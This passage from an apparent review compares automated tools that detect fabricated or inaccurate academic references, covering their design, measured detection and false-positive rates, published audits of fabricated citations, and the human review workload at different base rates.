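A researcher may cite a 2020 preprint that a journal published in 2022 with a new title or another author. Both versions are real, but an index may return only one. If the index returns only the journal version, the year and venue in a reference to the preprint look wrong. CiteCheck's instructions to the model suggest a score of 6 or 7 when the year is off by one or two, so the checker could report a correct reference to the preprint as inaccurate.

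CiteAudit allows some difference in venue and year for this reason, but this can hide real mistakes. Kim and colleagues include two such mistakes in their test set: a preprint cited as a conference paper although no conference published it, and a preprint cited with the wrong venue and year. The best solution is to collect all the versions and compare the reference with each. The AtomGPT tool partly does this by taking the best score from several candidates, but each extra candidate also increases the chance that a fabricated reference will match one.

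Two unrelated papers can also have nearly the same title, so a search by title may return the wrong one. The author comparison will then count against a correct reference. Checking several candidates helps with this too, if the search returns both papers.

### Absence from one database

No index contains every paper. Suppose each of three indexes lacks a random 30% of genuine papers. A checker that flags a reference when any index has no match would flag 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of genuine references. A checker that flags a reference only when all three have no match would flag 0.3³, or 2.7%.

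Kim and colleagues found a difference of this size with real databases. Flagging a reference if any of three databases lacked it gave a false-positive rate of 73%. Flagging it only if all three lacked it cut the rate to 5%. Language models with search tools tended to follow the first policy without being told to, flagging a reference as soon as one look-up found nothing.

The chance that a missing reference is fabricated also depends on how common fabrication is. Suppose that 2% of references are fabricated and that no index contains any of them. With the hypothetical gaps above, a reference missing from one index has a 6% chance of being fabricated. One missing from all three has a 43% chance, so it is still more likely to be real.

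The published procedure for *CheckIfExist* has a related weakness. It confirms only the authors that all three indexes list for a paper and treats the rest as possible fabrications. If one index lacks a genuine paper, the procedure treats all of the paper's authors as suspect. The working program may handle this case differently.

The calculation for three indexes also assumes that their gaps are unrelated, which is untrue for many kinds of source. For example, a United States court opinion missing from three academic indexes is no more suspicious than one missing from a single index. The checker needs to search a legal database, and if the opinion is missing there too, Naboulsi's label "unverifiable" is the safer verdict.

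HalluCiteChecker would probably also flag most books on history or law, because its default databases (the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP) mainly cover computing, mathematics and physics. Users can add a library catalogue or another database of their own. CiteCheck and CiteAudit also search the web and may find a book that the indexes lack, but neither team reports a separate test on books.

Bibliographic indexes cover literature in languages other than English unevenly. According to *CheckIfExist*, Crossref may lack regional journals and older publications, while OpenAlex covers more non-English work but has records of varying quality. Matching can fail even when the record exists. If a reference gives an English translation of a Chinese title and the index has only the original, the two titles share almost no characters. Authors' names can also have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.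 A checker for this literature would need to search for the original title and accept different spellings of names.

### Rules first, then a model, then a person

A formula takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, while a language model handles abbreviations and incomplete records better but may raise more false alarms. Kim and colleagues combine the two. A rule-based program called bibtex-updater first labels each reference verified, hallucinated or uncertain, and a language model then checks only the uncertain ones, making up to five look-ups for each.

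In their main test, the rules settled about 86% of the references. That leaves about 140 of every 1,000 for the model, which settled roughly half of the ones it checked, so about 70 would still have no verdict. A cautious user can leave those undecided, while one who wants to catch more fabrications can flag them and accept more false alarms.

These shares will differ on other reference lists. More than half of the references in the test were fabricated, and nearly all came from machine-learning conferences. Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test, so its results probably overstate how well it works. It settled a smaller share of references on biomedical papers and other areas of computer science, so the model and any human reviewers would have more left to check there.

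This design limits the harm from a model that flags too readily, because the model never sees a reference that the rules have verified. But it also cannot correct a mistake that the rules made with confidence. CiteAudit has the same weakness in a different form. It gives separate jobs to five cooperating agents, which are programs built mostly around language models:

1. One agent extracts the reference and its fields.
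2. A second looks for a similar reference among those already verified, and accepts a close enough match at once.
3. A third searches the web.
4. A fourth searches Google Scholar and publishers' pages if the web evidence is insufficient.
5. A fifth compares the reference with the evidence from each search.

A rejection after the web search leads to another search, but an acceptance at any stage ends the process. The agent that looks through saved references is the riskiest part because it accepts anything with an overall similarity above 0.92 (where 1 is identical) without a new search. A reference that differs from a saved one only by a wrong year or an invented coauthor could plausibly pass.

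A person should make the final decision, especially if a flag could lead to an accusation of misconduct. The reviewer needs to see the closest matching record, the fields that differ from it and a list of the databases searched. A score alone is much less useful, since a score of 60 could come from a genuine paper with an abbreviated author list or a real title with mostly invented authors. HalluCiteChecker highlights suspect references in the PDF, and the AtomGPT tool shows the score for each field.

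Automatic correction also needs a human check. *CheckIfExist* can replace a faulty entry with the details from the matching record. If the match is wrong, this could replace a fabricated reference with a real one that does not support the claim.

### Speed and running cost

The times in this table are not directly comparable, because each covers different steps.

| Tool | Splits the fields with | Searches | Compares with | Time per reference |
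|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Rules | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | A formula | At least 0.8 s in a batch |
| AtomGPT tool | A language model | Semantic Scholar | A formula | Not reported |
| CiteCheck | Rules, then a language model | arXiv, three indexes, the web | A language model | 8.7 s for the search alone |
| CiteAudit | A model that reads page images | Saved references, the web, Google Scholar | A language model | About 1.1 s |
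| HalluCiteChecker | A small neural network | Copies of three databases | Title similarity | 0.14–0.68 s |

HalluCiteChecker was fastest on a MacBook Pro with an M3 chip, where it took 142 milliseconds per reference, including 122 to read the PDF and 16 to search its stored databases. It checked 100 conference papers in about 12 minutes. On a slower Windows laptop, each paper took up to 35 seconds. Sakai and colleagues chose an offline design because reviewers may not be allowed to send confidential manuscripts to outside services. The offline design also lets authors and reviewers use the same version of the databases and get the same result. However, the stored databases lack any paper that appeared after their last update.

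In CiteCheck, the search took an average of 6.3 seconds for a correct reference and 13.0 seconds for a fabricated one, not counting the language model's comparison. A correct reference often matches early, while a fabricated one tends to go through every index and then a web search, which takes about 6 seconds.

Shi and colleagues report that CiteAudit takes 11.2 presumably seconds to check ten references, though their results do not give the unit. They put the price at $0.50 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and $3.00 per million output tokens, but do not give a price per reference. If checking one took 5,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, it would cost about a third of a cent, excluding the extraction model, which ran on a computing cluster.

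Checking references with rules is much cheaper than using a language model. Kim and colleagues report that bibtex-updater costs a fraction of a cent per reference, 100 to 1,000 times less than a language model. *CheckIfExist* is free to use.

Rate limits can matter more than price. *CheckIfExist* waits 0.8 seconds between references to comply with the indexes' rules, which adds about 40 seconds for a list of 50. Kim and colleagues' Semantic Scholar key allowed one request per second. At that rate, checking 100,000 references would take nearly 28 hours, even with one search each.

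A blocked service can stop a checker completely. When Kim and colleagues tried to test a tool called HaRC, Google Scholar blocked its searches, and the tool kept retrying and did not finish a single reference in 150 seconds. With a different setting, it finished within seconds but gave no verdict and reported no error, which a user could easily mistake for a clean result. The AtomGPT tool can instead make a genuine paper look fabricated, because it scores a reference zero if Semantic Scholar limits its requests and returns nothing.

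## Measured error rates of reference checkers

HALLMARK, a test set by Kim and colleagues, provides the most detailed comparison of reference checkers. It has 2,526 entries, of which 1,036 are genuine and 1,490 contain one of 14 types of error. Most checkers that caught nearly all the faulty entries also flagged many genuine ones. Other tests show much the same pattern, except where developers tested their own tools.

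### How Kim and colleagues built HALLMARK

The genuine entries come from DBLP, an index of computer-science papers, and nearly all describe papers from five machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues obtained the faulty entries in four ways. A program altered genuine entries, for example by replacing one paper's authors with another's. Language models wrote realistic references to papers that do not exist. The researchers wrote some entries by hand to get past particular checks, and collected 108 more from real incidents.

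They sorted the error types by how much work a person would need to find each one:

| Work needed | Error types |
|---|---|
| One look-up at most | DOI that leads nowhere; venue that does not exist; placeholder authors; future date |
| Comparing several fields | Real authors with an invented title; wrong venue; another paper's authors; preprint cited as a published paper; real DOI with invented details; details mixed from several papers; missing coauthors |
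| Close comparison or several sources | Title wrong by a word or two; complete invention with realistic details; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

HALLMARK contains roughly equal numbers of each error type, but real errors are less evenly distributed. Of 72 real faulty references that Kim and colleagues classified, 40 were complete inventions and only 3 listed another paper's authors. Subtle errors therefore affect a checker's overall detection rate on HALLMARK much more than they would in everyday use.

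### Results on the same entries

The main test used 1,119 of the entries, about 606 of them faulty and 513 genuine. "No tools" in the table means the model judged each reference from memory.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI look-up alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no tools | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.1, no tools | 83.7% | 41.1% |
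| GPT-5.1 with database tools | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater (rules only) | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools | 99.0% | 3.7% |

DOI look-up misses any faulty reference that has a working DOI or none at all. Among the twelve models without tools, the false-positive rate ranged from 5.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a separate test of smaller models, some open-weight models flagged more than 95% of all entries, so their high detection rates don't show that they can tell faulty references from valid ones.

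The two-stage design in the last row has by far the best combination of rates, but Kim and colleagues call its result an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. Some of the error types mirror the tool's own checks. On a second set of 831 entries, the two-stage design's false-positive rate was 5.8%.

The last two rows are also slightly inconsistent. The combination has fewer false positives than bibtex-updater alone, even though the second stage cannot withdraw a flag raised by the first. The two rows presumably come from different runs or settings of the tool.

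### Where the checkers failed

Database tools can make a good model worse at recognising genuine references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.7% of them from memory and 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater as a tool. Models with tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. GPT-5.1 did much better when Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater on every entry and put the result in the prompt. Its false-positive rate fell to 14.4%, though its detection rate also fell to 84.3%. On the second set of entries, the false-positive rate was higher, at about 26%.

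Models also tend to wrongly flag papers that appeared after their training data ended. On 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate without tools rose from 41.1% to 75.9%, and eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7%. Opus 4.7 flagged only 7.3% and Sonnet 4.6 12.0%, about the same as for older papers in the same round of tests. These two models have some of the most recent training data in the group, so they may have memorized the papers. A test of whether Opus 4.7 could name a paper's authors from its title suggested that memorization was not the whole explanation, but Kim and colleagues treat this evidence as preliminary.

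Reminding the models when their training data ended reduced the false alarms, mostly because the models then gave no verdict. Database tools may not solve the problem either, because databases are slow to add new papers.

Models most often missed authors taken from another paper and titles wrong by a word or two. Without tools, GPT-5.1 caught at least 74% of the errors in each of the other nine main types. Sonnet 4.6 missed about 8% of faulty entries overall and did worst on the same two types. Catching either type requires exact knowledge of the real record, which a model working from memory often lacks.

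Failing to catch a wrong author list is a serious weakness, because language models often make that error. Failing to catch a near-miss title may matter less. Kim and colleagues made some of these titles by replacing a word, but others by removing an article, switching between British and American spelling or deleting the hyphen from "self-supervised". A reader could still find the paper from such a title, so a checker that accepts it does little harm.

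### When inaccurate references no longer count as fabricated

HALLMARK gives a checker credit for flagging a real paper cited with the wrong venue. That flag is a false positive if the checker's job is to find references to works that do not exist. Kim and colleagues re-scored the results, counting flags as false positives for four error types that cite a real work with wrong details, and bibtex-updater alone then ranked above the two-stage design.

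A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If all 14 types were equally common, those four would account for about 173 of the 606 faulty entries. The two-stage design missed only about 6 faulty entries, so it must have flagged at least 167 of the 173. Counting those four types as genuine would raise its false positives from 19 to at least 186 among 686 genuine references, or 27%.

By itself, bibtex-updater missed about 109 faulty entries. Its new false-positive rate would be about 24% if these were spread evenly over the types, and 13% if they were all among the four types. Under this definition, every inaccurate reference that a checker catches counts as a false positive. The original scoring therefore suits someone who wants wrong venues and author lists corrected, while the revised one suits someone looking only for invented works.

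### CiteAudit and CiteCheck on their own tests

Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit, their five-agent checker, on two sets of references. For the generated set, they took 3,586 genuine references from public bibliographic records and made 2,500 fake ones by altering titles, authors and other details. The real-world set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones, mostly from papers and preprints, and the team checked the labels by hand. In both sets, a real work with a wrong detail counts as fake. The table gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, calculated from their published counts.

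| Checker | Generated set | Real-world set |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% / 3.8% | 95.1% / 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% / 0% | 78.4% / 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% / 14.2% | 75.2% / 14.3% |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 72.4% / 17.4% | 72.4% / 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% / 93.8% | 74.7% / 26.2% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the generated set is realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in it as in the manuscripts. But that comparison leaves out the genuine references. From the generated set to the manuscripts, GPTZero's false-positive rate nearly tripled and GPT-5.2's rose from zero to almost half. The genuine references in the generated set came from clean records, while those in manuscripts have abbreviations, missing fields and typing errors. This probably explains the rise for GPTZero and GPT-5.2, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell.

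CiteAudit did well on both sets, and its false-positive rate on real manuscripts is the more useful result. The comparison with general-purpose models is less certain because Shi and colleagues found that commercial models did not reliably search when told to, so some of the general-purpose models' verdicts may have come from memory.

To calibrate and test CiteCheck, Khajavi and colleagues started with 982 genuine physics references. They left 356 unchanged and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to put wrong details into 300 and turn the other 326 into references to papers that do not exist. They used 190 of the resulting references to set CiteCheck's cut-offs and tested it on the other 792. CiteCheck assigned the right label (correct, inaccurate or fabricated) to 88.9%. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples, reached 83.2%.

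They also report an F1 score for each label. F1 combines the share of a label's uses that are correct with the share of its cases that the checker finds:

F1 = 2 × correct uses ÷ (2 × correct uses + wrong uses + missed cases)

CiteCheck was much better at deciding whether a work exists than at deciding whether its details are right. Its F1 was 98.3% for fabricated references, 86.1% for correct ones and 81.7% for inaccurate ones. The test had about 263 fabricated references, so an F1 of 98.3% implies only about nine errors in which CiteCheck missed a fabrication or labelled a real work as fabricated. In the other errors, roughly 79, it confused correct references with inaccurate ones.

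The test was fairly easy in one respect, because 85% of the original references were on arXiv, which CiteCheck can search directly. Khajavi and colleagues acknowledge that a field with poor index coverage would be a harder test. Web search also raised the accuracy of the general-purpose models when they had no worked examples, from 70.1% to 81.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 55.6% to 78.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harm from tools in HALLMARK therefore seems to come from how the models used them, which is also how Kim and colleagues interpret it.

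Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT tool only on fabricated references, using 100 that GPTZero's staff had confirmed in NeurIPS 2025 papers. The tool labelled 66 "likely hallucinated" and 28 "partial", so it detected 66% or 94% of them, depending on whether "partial" counts as a flag.

### Five public tools in an outside trial

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools developed by others. They used 104 references from three scholarly documents and checked each by hand, finding 71 genuine and 33 with problems. The problems included wrong authors, venues and DOIs, as well as works they could not verify. The rates in this table come from their published counts.

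| Tool | Problem references flagged | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

None of these tools was reliable enough to use without human review. About half of the flags from four of them were wrong, even though nearly a third of the references had problems. HalRef did no better than chance, flagging genuine references slightly more often than faulty ones. This may be partly because it is designed for papers in the style of ACL conferences.

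HalluCiteChecker probably has the lowest rates in both columns because it compares only titles, which gives it fewer reasons to flag a reference. Hallucinator flagged 39% of genuine references even though it searches at least nine databases. Badalova and Mayr name errors in extracting references from PDFs as one common cause of problems.

The sample is small, so HalluCiteChecker's actual false-positive rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 40%. In addition, 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. The trial is good evidence that these tools raise many false alarms, but weak evidence about which of the better ones is best.

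### Database look-up compared with a person's verdict

Naboulsi compared an automatic look-up of 50 citations in five databases with the judgments of a person who had not seen its verdicts. The two agreed on 46% of the citations. Agreement rose to 96% when a language model with web search reviewed the citations that the databases had not confirmed.

Only six of the 50 citations were fabricated, so the 46% mainly reflects real works that the databases failed to confirm and is not a detection rate. The 96% is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every citation real would have scored 88%.

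Naboulsi therefore ran a harder check on 150 citations from the main study, with more fabrications in the sample. With results weighted to match the study, the combined system was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for labeling every citation real. It caught 78.1% of the fabricated citations, and 78.1% of the citations it labeled fabricated were fabricated.

When the language model overruled the databases and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. Of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed, only 12 were genuine. A database match was therefore much weaker evidence than the model's judgment, at least with Naboulsi's matching rules. Naboulsi alone supplied the human labels, so there is no measure of how often two people would have disagreed.

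### Why the figures do not form one ranking

The tests differ in what they count as an error, and this alone can change which of two checkers scores higher. They also differ in the share of faulty references, which was 14% in CiteAudit's real-world set, 64% in CiteCheck's test and 100% in the AtomGPT tool's. That share affects precision, accuracy and F1. CiteAudit's detection and false-positive rates were similar on its two sets, but its precision was 95% on the generated set and 75% on the real-world set, where fakes were rarer.

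Researchers also count undecided references in different ways. In the main HALLMARK results, bibtex-updater has a detection rate of 82.0% because Kim and colleagues count its undecided entries as genuine. If they leave those entries out, as they do for the language models, the rate is 99.2%. For the two-stage design, they count an entry as faulty if neither stage could settle it.

The form of the references also affects the measured error rates. HALLMARK supplies structured entries, so its results exclude errors a checker makes when extracting references from a PDF. Badalova and Mayr used full PDFs where a tool accepted them, which is closer to how an editor would use the tool.

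A single checker's error rate can change over time or with the wording of its prompt. Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the genuine HALLMARK entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues changed only the prompt's wording, and models' false-positive rates moved by 10 to 37 points, though their ranking hardly changed. Naboulsi's language model flagged 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations was nearly the same. The rate then stayed at about 50%. Users should retest a checker regularly on references whose status they know.

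Developers report much lower false-positive rates than outside testers do. Kim and colleagues' two-stage design and CiteAudit had rates of 4% to 6% in their developers' tests, while the five tools in Badalova and Mayr's trial had rates of 28% to 75%. Because these are different tools, the gap does not measure how much developers' tests overstate accuracy. Measuring that would require running CiteAudit, CiteCheck or bibtex-updater on references that its developers did not choose. *CheckIfExist* gives no accuracy figures for its tool, so developer and outside results cannot be compared for that tool either.

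Some of the gap probably comes from developers testing their own tools. A developer chooses the definition of an error, the type of reference and often the cut-offs, and these choices tend to suit the tool. Until outside tests exist, the developers' figures are best treated as measures of how a checker performs in favourable conditions.

### Whether a real source supports the claim

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, by Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), tests how well eight language models judge whether a genuine source supports the sentence that cites it, which none of the tests above measures. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, wanted to know whether cheap models could supply the reward when a developer trains another model to cite well.

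Each judge received 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. For each pair, it decided whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether the page supported it. In one example, a claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so it does not support the claim.

The pairs of claims and sources came from a long report on 25 subjects, including beekeeping and black holes. Leung and colleagues deliberately inserted false statements and unsuitable sources. Only 18.4% of the claims were supported, while 79.3% of the sources were relevant.

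On relevance, F1 scores ranged from 0.700 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.908 for GPT-5-mini, but a judge that called every source relevant would score 0.885, higher than six of the eight models. Support is the more informative test, because a judge that accepted every claim would score only 0.31. The models scored between 0.649 and 0.750 on support, and their confidence intervals all overlap, so the test does not show which is best. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5-mini came close at less than a twentieth of the estimated cost.

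Judges with the same F1 can make opposite kinds of error. Leung and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If p is the share of claims with support and s is the share that the judge accepts, then:

κ = 1 − (1 − F1)(p + s) ÷ (p + s − 2ps)

Since κ, F1 and p are known, this gives s, and from s the approximate rates in the table.

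| Judge | F1 for support | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 68% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 63% | 2–3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 81% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 81% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 82% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 55% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 53% | 2–3% |

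GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost identical F1 scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is stricter. If these rates held and each model checked 1,000 claims, 800 of them supported, GPT-5.4-mini would reject about 145 supported claims and accept about 28 unsupported ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro would reject about 360 supported claims and accept about 4 unsupported ones. As a training reward, GPT-5.4-mini would more often reward unsupported citations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would more often penalise supported ones.

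The highest scores call for some caution, because GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, the leaders on relevance and support, also helped create the answer key. Leung and colleagues had six models label every pair, and a person reviewed the labels and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. When the six agreed, the final answer usually matched the labels from GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6. On the 378 disputed decisions, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini replaced Opus 4.6 as leader on support. The six models agreed with the person on only 43% to 67% of the disputed support decisions.

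Other researchers also find it hard to judge whether a source supports a claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) cites a benchmark on which even strong models struggled and recommends treating any single verdict as uncertain. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify.

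*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a better result for Chinese legal research reports, with a kappa of 0.82 between a language model and a legal expert. That figure also covers whether the cited law or case exists and applies to the question, so agreement on support alone may be higher or lower.

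## Screening finished papers for fabricated references

A conference or journal can run a reference checker on every paper it receives. The share of the checker's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate of fabricated references, which ranges in published audits from one in 24,000 to one in 50.

### Two audits of millions of papers

The *Lancet* audit found about one fabricated reference in 24,000, and a steep rise in the share of papers with at least one. That share was one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

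The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because clinical guidelines often rely on reviews. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

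The timing suggests that language models caused much of the rise, but the audit cannot show where any one reference came from. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the letter that reported the audit, also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research papers. Two authors appeared on eleven papers in the same surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total, a pattern that fits a paper mill.

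A second audit found a much higher rate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. (This is a different team from the one that tested publication-year limits in prompts.) The papers came from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, the social-science server SSRN, and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, the archive that the *Lancet* team used. The method had four steps:

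1. A program searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that did not look like academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The program looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
4. The researchers compared the unmatched share with its level before language models came into wide use, and counted only the excess as fabricated.

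This method assumes that ordinary errors and database gaps stayed at their earlier level and that fabrication explains the rest. It does not label individual references as fabricated.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That came to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued until December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for the whole of 2025.

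### Why the two audits differ

For PubMed Central, one audit implies that one in every 370 references is fabricated, while the *Lancet* audit implies one in every 24,000, a 65-fold difference. Timing explains part of the gap, because the *Lancet* figure is an average that includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare. At the end of 2025, the *Lancet* rate was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 references checked per paper, that is about one in 7,700, still a 20-fold difference from the other audit.

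Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which references each team checked. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). PubMed has no record of an invented paper, so a fabricated reference is less likely than a genuine one to have an identifier, and the excluded references may include most of the fabricated ones. If they included all the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimated, only about 1.2% of the excluded references would be fabricated, which is quite plausible.

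The *Lancet* team also filtered out doubtful cases and checked results by hand. The medical magazine *Practical Neurology* points out that this check estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references the team had missed. The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum.

Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high or too low. It could be too high if authors began to cite more very recent preprints or obscure reports after 2022, since the unmatched share would then rise without any fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, argues that large automated audits give only broad estimates unless someone carefully verifies the results by hand. The figure could be too low because the matching tolerated misspelled titles and accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing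 it. A fabricated reference that authors had copied from one another could therefore pass as real.

The true rate in PubMed Central for late 2025 probably lies between one in 7,700 and one in 370. It may well be closer to one in 370, because the *Lancet* team excluded so many references.

### Conference papers

Sakai and colleagues checked their suspect references by hand, so their audit of ACL conferences does not depend on a baseline. Of 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025, 295 contained at least one fabricated reference. The number rose from 20 papers in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the share was 3.7%. These are minimum figures, because the team examined only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue.

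Kim and colleagues report that GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker, found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 (1.1%). According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, the *GhostCite* team found invalid citations in 1.07% of 56,000 papers. In that team's survey of researchers, 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them, and 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

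These percentages are shares of papers, and a paper at these conferences has about 42 references. The 275 affected ACL papers from 2025 imply that at least 1 in about 1,600 references was fabricated. This is a minimum because the count stopped at the first fabricated reference in each paper, but most affected papers probably had only a few. In all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose far more slowly than the share with no more than a tenth unmatched. A reviewer who checks two or three references in a paper with only a few fabricated ones will usually find nothing wrong.

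### What share of flags would be right

When Claude Opus 4.7 judged references from memory in the HALLMARK test, it detected 90.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the genuine ones. Suppose that a conference uses it to check 50,000 references, from about 1,200 papers, and that 2% are fabricated. There are then 1,000 fabricated references and 49,000 genuine ones:

correct flags = 0.906 × 1,000 = 906

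wrong flags = 0.154 × 49,000 = 7,546

precision = 906 ÷ (906 + 7,546) = 10.7%

About one flag in nine is correct. Kim and colleagues assumed the 2% base rate for HALLMARK rather than measuring it. Among the published collections above, only SSRN has a rate close to 2%. The assumption may suit unscreened submissions better, since Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 2.2% in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected.

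The next table repeats the calculation at other base rates. It also covers the two-stage design, in which rules settle most references and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks the rest, with a detection rate of 99.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. Each cell lists correct flags, wrong flags, and the share of all flags that are correct, in that order.

| Base rate | Opus 4.7 from memory | Two-stage design |
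|---|---|---|
| 40% (raw output of a model) | 18,120 / 4,620 / 4 in 5 | 19,800 / 1,110 / 19 in 20 |
| 2% (HALLMARK's assumption) | 906 / 7,546 / 1 in 9 | 990 / 1,813 / 1 in 3 |
| 0.27% (Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central) | 122 / 7,679 / 1 in 64 | 134 / 1,845 / 1 in 15 |
| 0.004% (*Lancet* audit) | 2 / 7,700 / 1 in 4,000 | 2 / 1,850 / 1 in 900 |

A checker that is useful on a chatbot's draft can therefore be nearly useless on a medical journal's past papers. When fabrication is rare, a higher detection rate hardly improves precision. If Opus 4.7 caught every fabricated reference at the 2% base rate, its precision would rise only from 10.7% to 11.7%. Cutting its false-positive rate to 3.7% instead would raise precision to about 33%.

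At the *Lancet* base rate, a checker must wrongly flag no more than about one genuine reference in 24,000 for half of its flags to be right. No checker in the published tests comes close to that rate, which explains why the *Lancet* team added filters, a language model and hand checks to its database searches.

Sakai and colleagues' audit shows how this works with real papers. Their database search flagged just 0.55% of all references, spread over 2,950 papers, but the hand check confirmed a fabricated reference in only 10% of those papers. The more flags a paper had, the more likely it was to contain one:

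| Flags in the paper | Papers | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

Sakai and colleagues recommend a closer look at papers with three or four flags. This is a good way to decide which papers to check first, but a conference that checked only papers with four or more flags would have found just 59 of the 295 affected papers.

### Hours of review

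Suppose that a person needs five minutes to check one flag, which means finding the entry in the PDF, searching for the work and comparing the details. The true time will vary, since a genuine book with no online record takes much longer to confirm than a misspelled title. For the same 50,000 references, the workload would be:

| | Opus 4.7 from memory | Two-stage design |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at a 2% base rate | 8,452 | 2,803 |
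| Hours of review | 704 | 234 |
| Minutes per fabricated reference found | 47 | 14 |
| Hours at the *Lancet* base rate | 642 | 154 |

At a 2% base rate, the two-stage design saves two thirds of the work and finds 84 more fabricated references. At the *Lancet* base rate, finding two fabricated references still takes 154 hours with this design.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. If they averaged 41.6 references each, as ACL papers do, they would contain about 810,000 references. At the 2% base rate, having one person review each flag would take about 11,400 hours with Opus 4.7 and 3,800 hours with the two-stage design. If three people reviewed each flag, the two-stage design would also take about 11,400 hours.

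These estimates are probably optimistic, because extracting references from PDFs adds false alarms and the two-stage design's error rates come from its developers' own test.

### Journals and conferences

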